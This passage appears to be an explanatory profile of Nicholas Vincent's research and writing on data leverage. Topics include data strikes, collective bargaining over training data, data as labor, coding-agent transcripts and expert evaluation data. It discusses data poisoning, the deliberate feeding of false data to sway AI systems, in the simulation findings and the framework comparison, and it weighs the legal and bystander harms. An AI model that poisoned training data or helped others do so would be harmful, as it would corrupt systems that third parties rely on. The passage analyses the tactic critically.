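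The team also simulated groups of 10, 20 or 50 MovieLens users changing their ratings to promote or demote ten films. A group's size mattered more than how similar its members' tastes were. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, while a group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other.

These groups planted or changed data, which is closer to *data poisoning* than to a strike. Two groups that withhold data from the same company should mostly add to each other's effect, so the result is a warning mainly for campaigns that try to teach a system something specific. Karan and Vincent continued this work with Prabhat Kalle and Sundaram in *Sync or Sink* (2025), which covers noise and multiple groups.

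### From film ratings to large AI models

All of these systems are small by current standards, and some were old when Vincent studied them. This is partly unavoidable because the method involves training a system repeatedly. He and Hecht trained 70 models per task for the contribution study alone. Vincent wrote in his thesis that even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might be too expensive to study this way.

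The simulations also assume that people will take part. Vincent considers a 30% strike realistic because surveys in Europe and the United States found that 28 to 35% of consumers had at some point boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. His own survey with Hanlin Li found a similar share of Americans protesting against at least one of five technology companies, but no more than 18% against any single one. These surveys don't show that 30% of people would strike against the same company at the same time.

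A real company would also respond to a strike. It might keep using its old model, which was trained on the strikers' data, rather than delete that data and retrain as the simulated company does. Vincent's thesis mentions an encouraging precedent, in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete a facial recognition model along with the data behind it. Companies can also run simulations like his on much better data, work out which users they can do without, and prepare for a strike.

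The size of modern training sets is a more basic problem. Vincent concedes in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, a newsletter post from March 2026, that larger training sets have reduced the effect of any one person or small group. He writes that one person's data might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90% in a dataset of ten people, but might add only 0.001 points, a figure he says he made up, in a dataset of 10 million. This is consistent with the strike's weaker effect on the larger MovieLens dataset. He now thinks it is "harder than ever before" for collective action to significantly harm an AI model's general abilities.

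Vincent thinks data leverage could still work, because a few experts may control data that a company needs for a specialized task. He expects AI companies to try to depend less on the public by using licensed, private and synthetic data. In his view, that "just pushes leverage toward scarce data".

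## His proposals and public writing on bargaining over data

Simulations can estimate how much a group could affect an AI system. To use that influence, the group also needs laws that let it act and someone to negotiate for it. Most of Vincent's proposals are about how to provide those laws and negotiators.

### The data leverage framework

Vincent published his framework in 2021 with Hanlin Li, Nicole Tilly, Chancellor and Hecht. It covers three tactics, which they call "data levers": data strikes, conscious data contribution and data poisoning, which means deliberately giving a system false or misleading data.

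The framework compares the tactics by how hard they are to take part in, what legal and ethical problems they raise, and how much they could achieve.

| Tactic | Barriers to taking part | Legal and ethical problems | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data strike | Moderate: participants get a worse service | Lower: but deleting old data requires privacy laws | Moderate: small groups achieve little, large ones a lot |
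| Data poisoning | Higher: it takes time and may take technical skill | Higher: it is deceptive and may be illegal | Moderate: small groups can have large effects, but companies may catch them |
| Conscious data contribution | Lower: people can keep using the original service | Moderate: it may expose other people's data or improve a harmful technology | Moderate: small groups can have large effects, but returns diminish |

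These ratings are the team's judgments based on earlier research, not measurements. All three tactics get the same rating for impact, so an organizer would have to choose mainly by the other two criteria or by the size of the group.

Vincent and his co-authors have the most doubts about data poisoning. It could fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. Whether people regard it as protest or sabotage will depend on the country and the case. It also hurts bystanders. Someone who lies on a dating site to protect their privacy gives other users worse matches, and false data could do serious harm in a system that blocks hate speech or supports medical decisions. They think poisoning a shared resource such as Wikipedia would very probably do more harm than good. They also warn that hate groups already manipulate search results and could use any tools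 built for data leverage.

In the framework, Vincent and his colleagues ask policymakers for three kinds of law. Portability laws would let people take their data to a competitor, and transparency laws would let them see what companies collect. Deletion laws would support data strikes, but only if they covered trained models as well as stored records. Otherwise a company could delete the records and keep what its model had learned from them, which the team calls "data laundering". The team notes that such laws could also protect privacy.

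In *The Dimensions of Data Labor* (2023), Li, Vincent and colleagues examined why some people have more bargaining power over their data than others. They list six dimensions: whether people know that a system is recording them, whether they know how their data makes money, whether they produce it together, whether anyone can use it, how easily others could replace them, and whether producing it is part of how they earn a living. For example, someone who writes in a language with little training data is hard to replace, while Wikipedia's editors can't stop a company from using articles that anyone may copy.

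### Collective bargaining for information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that organizations representing many data creators negotiate with AI companies. Its argument is mostly economic. The paper appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The argument begins with the fact that information is expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. In a competitive market, prices fall toward the cost of supplying one more copy, so whoever paid to produce the information can't recover the money. Societies have found partial solutions, including copyright and patents, secrecy, public funding for science, and monopolies large enough to profit from their own research.

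Producers have also had some protection because information can be hard to use. An expert might need weeks to find a valuable idea in a pile of technical papers. Vincent and colleagues argue that AI removes much of this protection by making it easier to extract ideas from published work, including ideas that copyright doesn't cover. An article or dataset could then become more useful to society while earning its creator less.

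They expect producers to respond by keeping more information secret or producing less of it. Governments would have to fund more of the information that stays public, and large firms would pay for research that suits their own business. Volunteers might also stop contributing to open science and free software if they came to think their work mostly helped private companies.

The paper also argues that power could become concentrated, because when everyone can analyze the same public information, the advantage goes to those with enough money to act on it. For example, if two companies use AI to find the same promising battery material in published research, the one that can afford a factory will make the profit. If larger pools of capital earn more in this way, investors have a reason to keep combining them and to let a few people or AI agents control them. The paper calls the extreme case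 a "capital singularity", in which one or very few actors hold most of the money, information and market power.

This last step is the weakest. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that it has been an open question whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns. They argue that with AI they will, but they have no model or data to show this. The case for bargaining doesn't depend on this claim, though, because journalists could lose their income to AI even if capital never became that concentrated.

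As a remedy, Vincent and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary that controls access to its members' information. A hundred local newspapers, for example, could appoint one representative to negotiate how much an AI company pays, what it may build with their articles and what it must disclose. The company could easily do without one newspaper but would find it harder to do without all of them. In the published abstract, they specify that the proposal is for small and medium-sized producers, who have little bargaining power alone.

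The first obstacle is antitrust law, because competitors who jointly set their terms of sale can look like a cartel. The paper proposes that competition authorities state that such bargaining is legal, or create exemptions for it. It also calls for research into better ways to estimate what data is worth, so that groups can recognize a good offer. Producers should also try to block AI companies from getting the same information without negotiating. This matters a great deal because the proposal is meant to solve the problem of cheap copying, and a company that can scrape the articles from another site has little reason to pay for them.

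Vincent and colleagues compare their proposal with two alternatives, one of which is direct government regulation of AI. They argue that AI companies have the political power to resist regulation, that rules are slow to adapt and hard to coordinate between countries, and that regulation alone is unlikely to restore the incentive to produce local information. But their plan also needs help from regulators, and the same companies could oppose it. Their best defense is probably that an antitrust exemption is a smaller request than a comprehensive AI law.

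The other alternative is to make AI models open, so that anyone can use them. They reply that the best models may stay closed, and that people need capital to profit even from a free model. Likewise, they argue that publishing all data gives the most to those best able to exploit it.

AI companies might object that this would make data more expensive. The paper responds that people provide better data when they have a stake in the result, which would also improve the models. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the effect. It also assumes that intermediaries will care about more than money and power, and says little about how members would remove one that didn't. In a footnote, it concedes that organized producers could themselves become an unhealthy cartel.

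On the paper's summary page, they call collective bargaining "not a cure-all" and list early examples, including Reddit's licensing deals and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA's negotiations over AI. The union is a much better example, because Reddit is selling what its users wrote. A project described in RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* is closer to the proposal. RadicalxChange and the OpenMined Foundation are building a tool that would let news organizations, or representatives of the whole sector, control who may train AI on their articles.

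### Public AI

Vincent also supports public AI, meaning AI systems that the public can use and hold to account. His October 2025 recap in Data Leverage, *How collective bargaining for information, public AI, and HCI research all fit together*, explains how public AI and collective bargaining support each other. People may be more willing to share data with a system that is accountable to them, and being able to withhold data gives them a way to keep it accountable.

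Public AI could also help with pricing data. Vincent suggests that a group of public labs share their experiments and partly trained models. If one lab trained with a collection of medical texts and another trained without it, for example, comparing their models would give some idea of what the texts were worth. Private companies can already make such comparisons, but they have little reason to show the results to the people selling them data.

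### The dispute over data as labor

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, an economics paper by Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, influenced Vincent's thesis. It suggests competition, a data labor movement and regulation as ways to counter the power of companies that get data for free.

The alternatives that Vincent left open in his thesis could lead to different policies. Sadowski's limits on how much data companies may hold would reduce their stockpiles, while people who bargain mostly accept that companies will hold the data and try to get better terms.

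In *Are We Horses?*, Kim and Vincent (2026) defend the labor view more directly. The title refers to economists' comparison of workers replaced by AI to horses replaced by cars. Kim and Vincent instead ask whether people using a digital platform are like horses leaving manure behind or like workers who help create something valuable. They answer that scrolling, clicking and solving the puzzles that websites use to block bots can be "a thin form of labor".

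They argue that the issue is whether a platform's terms are fair, rather than who owns the data. They draw on debates about household production, such as unpaid cooking and childcare, which creates value without a wage. They also draw on the law of unconscionable contracts, which lets a court refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. This answers at least part of Viljoen's criticism that the labor view treats data like property, because a person can object to an unfair contract without claiming to own anything.

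*Is Data Labor?* (2025), a paper in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, separates the everyday meaning of work from the purpose of labor regulation. Work in the everyday sense takes effort and deserves appreciation, and most data doesn't qualify. Labor regulation exists to protect people from the dangers of unequal bargaining, and users may face similar dangers. On this view, someone could support data unions even if they find it absurd to call scrolling a job. Vincent's proposals depend only on the claim about bargaining, so the word "labor" may lose him some support.

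It is less clear how much the unions could achieve. Kim and Vincent write in their abstract that data unions, strikes and rights to move or erase data "might give users modest forms of bargaining power". In Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the paper, *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts*, Miller quotes Vincent as saying that collective action "can reshape the digital economy". The abstract's claim is closer to what his simulations support.

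### Op-eds and the newsletter

Vincent wrote op-eds for *Wired* and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* between 2022 and 2024, but most of his public writing is in his newsletter, Data Leverage. His site's index, *Long Posts*, lists 40 essays. In the oldest, he argues that the millions of people whose writing trained GPT-3 deserve some of the credit for it. In later essays, he applies his terms to the news. He called the *New York Times*'s attempt to remove its articles from OpenAI's models a data strike, and described the Hollywood writers' strike as an early warning of labor disputes over AI.

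Two of Vincent's posts respond to the objection that any one person's work is worth almost nothing to a model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that the "individual work of most creators isn't valuable enough for it to matter". Meta later argued that a single book changes a model's benchmark results by 0.06%, which it called no different from noise.

Vincent's position, as summarized in Data Leverage, is that people should estimate the value of data for groups. His own work also finds that one person's data has little effect, so he doesn't need to dispute Meta's number. Each book can have a tiny value even if all the books together have a large one, just as a factory can replace any one worker but not the whole workforce. Adding up the individual values could also understate the total, because books can overlap, as Ana's and Ben's ratings did. Still, Meta's point is a problem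 for anyone hoping to negotiate alone, so an organizer has to recruit a lot of authors before a company will notice.

In October 2025, Vincent predicted in the newsletter that 2026 would bring evidence of AI getting worse in some areas because of damage to the communities that supply its data. By February 2026, he and Pham were trying to explain why models kept improving. He also predicted that at least one major AI company would call for legal or technical protection of its models' outputs, because competitors can train on them much as AI companies have trained on other people's writing.

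### Coding agents and the advice to opt out

In *The Coding Agent Data Deal*, Vincent (2026) turns to data that AI companies collect from their own users. He looks at coding agents, AI programs that write and run software for a user. Each session leaves a transcript that can include the user's instructions, the files the agent read and the tests it ran.

Vincent thinks these transcripts are unusually valuable because they show whether the AI succeeded. They record which tests a coding agent's work passed, and users usually come back to say what is broken, labeling the work as good or bad without being asked. Search engine logs don't show whether someone who closed the page found an answer or gave up. Vincent admits that his argument is fairly speculative, since outsiders don't know how the companies use the transcripts.

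Vincent advised even people who love AI to opt out of letting companies train on this data. In January 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Code transcripts for five years if users allowed training and for 30 days if they didn't. He found no way for ordinary subscribers to delete a single transcript from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Someone whose agent had opened a medical record by mistake could only close the account, or opt out and wait for the transcript to expire. These policies may have changed since. Vincent didn't suspect the companies of bad intentions, but he warned that users might be helping to train their own replacements, with no payment beyond cheap access to the agent.

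He also saw an opportunity in the transcripts that the agents save on users' own computers. A group could remove the private details, pool the transcripts and offer to sell them. An AI company is unlikely to pay for transcripts it already has, so members might first have to switch to the kind of access that businesses buy, which has stricter rules on data.

In March, *A Short Guide to Data Strikes* applied the same thinking to a dispute involving Anthropic, OpenAI and US public bodies. Vincent said he wasn't confident enough to take a strong position on the details, and instead explained how people could switch between AI products and control the use of their data.

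### Experts, evaluation and proof of origin

Vincent sees "massive potential" for leverage in *evaluation data*, the test questions and expert judgments that show how good an AI system is. A company can train a medical chatbot on scraped text, but it can't show that the advice is safe unless doctors check the answers. In Data Leverage, he predicts that at least one professional body, perhaps in medicine or law, will use this leverage by refusing to approve a capable model. He also expects AI companies to weaken it by hiring evaluators on short contracts and giving them few ways to talk to each other.

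He roughly estimates that testing one version of a model on 1,000 cases in each of 30 medical specialties, with ten doctors each spending half an hour on every case, would take 150,000 hours. At $200 an hour, that would cost $30 million. A leading AI company could afford this, so the doctors' power would come mainly from their ability to refuse the work together. They are better placed to do that than most people who produce data because they already have professional organizations and licenses that are hard to replace.

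In *The AI "Evaluation Crisis" Is an Opportunity to Get Data Flow Right*, Vincent (2026) argues that AI companies' need for experts could repair their relationship with the people who produce their data, which they neglected when they scraped the web. They took the text once and had no continuing ties with its writers, but now they need fresh judgments from people whose qualifications they can verify. Vincent hopes "data guilds" will supply these judgments, set standards and bargain for their members. He fears that a few large companies will instead control the work and hire people for insecure gigs.

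*Long Posts* makes a related proposal for *attestations*, shared records that prove how an AI system was made and tested. One might confirm that a doctor wrote a textbook chapter and agreed to its use in training. Another might confirm that a doctor reviewed 100 of the system's answers, and a third that a particular answer came from that system. A hospital choosing between two medical chatbots could then check these records as well as the chatbots' answers.

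Attestations also get around the copying problem. A rival can copy the textbook chapter, but it can't honestly claim that the doctor agreed or that anyone tested the rival's model. But the records are valuable only if somebody demands them, and Vincent concedes that most buyers may care more about price and quality. In that case, the demand would have to come from regulators, insurers or large customers. He also acknowledges that companies could pursue impressive numbers of doctors instead of better advice, and that making people's contributions visible doesn't by itself give them power.

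The post on the evaluation crisis was still the newest in June 2026, according to a copy of his site, *Data Leverage Garden*.

### AI safety and alignment

Vincent's stated views on AI safety are mostly about who controls AI systems. In his thesis, for example, he raises the idea of using data leverage to restrain AI behavior. In the same passage, he treats alignment as part of AI governance and notes the unsettled question of which values a system should follow. An early newsletter post, "Plural AI Data Alignment", is about measuring alignment by looking at the data that goes into a system.

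Vincent and colleagues make a more ambitious case in their paper on collective bargaining. They argue that a race to concentrate capital would favor people or AI systems willing to set safety aside, because caution would slow the others down. If nobody can stop or slow AI in general, they write, preventing such a race may be the best available way to reduce catastrophic risk. They therefore want AI safety advocates to fund and campaign for collective bargaining. This part of the argument depends on the feedback loop in capital, so it is less secure than the case for paying journalists.

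Their argument about testing relies on fewer assumptions. To find out what a powerful model can do, an evaluator needs information the model hasn't seen. If a few companies end up with all the important information, outsiders will have nothing left to test their models with. They therefore argue that governments, researchers and data guilds should keep some information private, even if they never sell any of it.
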